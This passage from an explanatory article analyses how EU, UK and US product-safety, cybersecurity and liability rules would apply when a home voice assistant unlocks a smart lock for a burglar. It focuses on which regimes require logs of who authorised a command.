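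In the burglary case, the assistant used valid credentials and no attacker was involved before the burglar entered, so a lock could meet every requirement on unauthorised access and still open. But the Act also requires products to record relevant internal activity, including access to their functions, though users can opt out of this recording. This requirement matters more under the liability directive, because a court must presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logs. A lock maker could still argue that the recording rule exists to detect hackers, not to prevent burglaries.

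### When a home controller becomes a safety component

The EU's AI Act, which is concerned with safety and fundamental rights, could treat a home assistant as "high-risk" if it is a safety component of a regulated product, but only if that product needs a third-party assessment. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, narrowed the category of safety components. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger their health and safety. AI that serves only the non-safety aspects of automation or convenience doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

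An AI system that closes a gas valve after detecting a leak is a plausible safety component, and gas appliances are among the regulated products. The assistant in the burglary case is a weaker candidate because, although its failure put someone in danger, a smart lock doesn't normally need a third-party assessment for health and safety reasons. Under the Omnibus, an assessment needed only because of radio interference doesn't count.

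The European Commission likewise expects many smart home appliances to fall outside the high-risk category in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026). The law firm William Fry, in *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, reads the draft the same way for most appliances intended for comfort, convenience or efficiency. The draft dates from May, before the Omnibus changed the definition.

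The EU AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. They will apply to the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, such as hiring, from 2 December 2027. High-risk systems must log events, but the Act doesn't require a home controller's log to record who authorised a command.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

In the UK, the security requirements of the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 have applied to connected consumer products since 29 April 2024, but they wouldn't have stopped the unlock command. Under the Act, manufacturers can't use universal or easily guessed default passwords, must tell people how to report security problems, and must state how long they will provide security updates.

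A British resident would seek compensation under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. It covers "loss of or damage to" property, which fits stolen jewellery better than the EU wording does. But the Act defines products as goods or electricity, so a claim over a cloud assistant is less certain than one over a physical lock. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, began reviewing these rules in 2025.

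The United States has no general federal law on product liability. State courts decide most claims, and they disagree about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed over the design of the chatbot Character.AI, but that case concerned a teenager's death, not a device in the home. Under a widely cited principle of American tort law, a company can remain liable for harm caused by someone else's crime if the danger of that crime is what made the company's conduct negligent. A burglary therefore doesn't necessarily protect the companies from liability when a lock fails to keep the burglar out.

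Federal security rules for home devices are mostly voluntary. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission adopted a voluntary label for connected products, the US Cyber Trust Mark. California has required reasonable security features in connected devices since 2020. The Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims, and in 2020 it settled with the smart lock maker Tapplock over claims that its locks were secure. That case concerned the company's promises and its protection of data, and did not involve a command from an assistant.

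### Does anyone have to record who authorised the action?

| Rules | Main concern | Must a home system record who authorised an action? |
|---|---|---|
| EU liability directive | Compensation | No, but failing to disclose evidence, or lacking logs that other laws require, can count against a company |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security against attackers | No, though products must record relevant activity unless the user opts out |
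| AI Act, high-risk rules | Safety and fundamental rights | No, though high-risk systems must log events |
| UK connected-product rules | Security against attackers | No |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Security against attackers | No general duty, and the label is voluntary |

An ordinary activity log may not show who authorised the action, because the lock would record the resident's account no matter who had spoken. The assistant would need to store the request, the evidence of who made it and any confirmation with the command. The assistant, hub and lock would also need to record the same reference number, so that an investigator could match the three companies' records.
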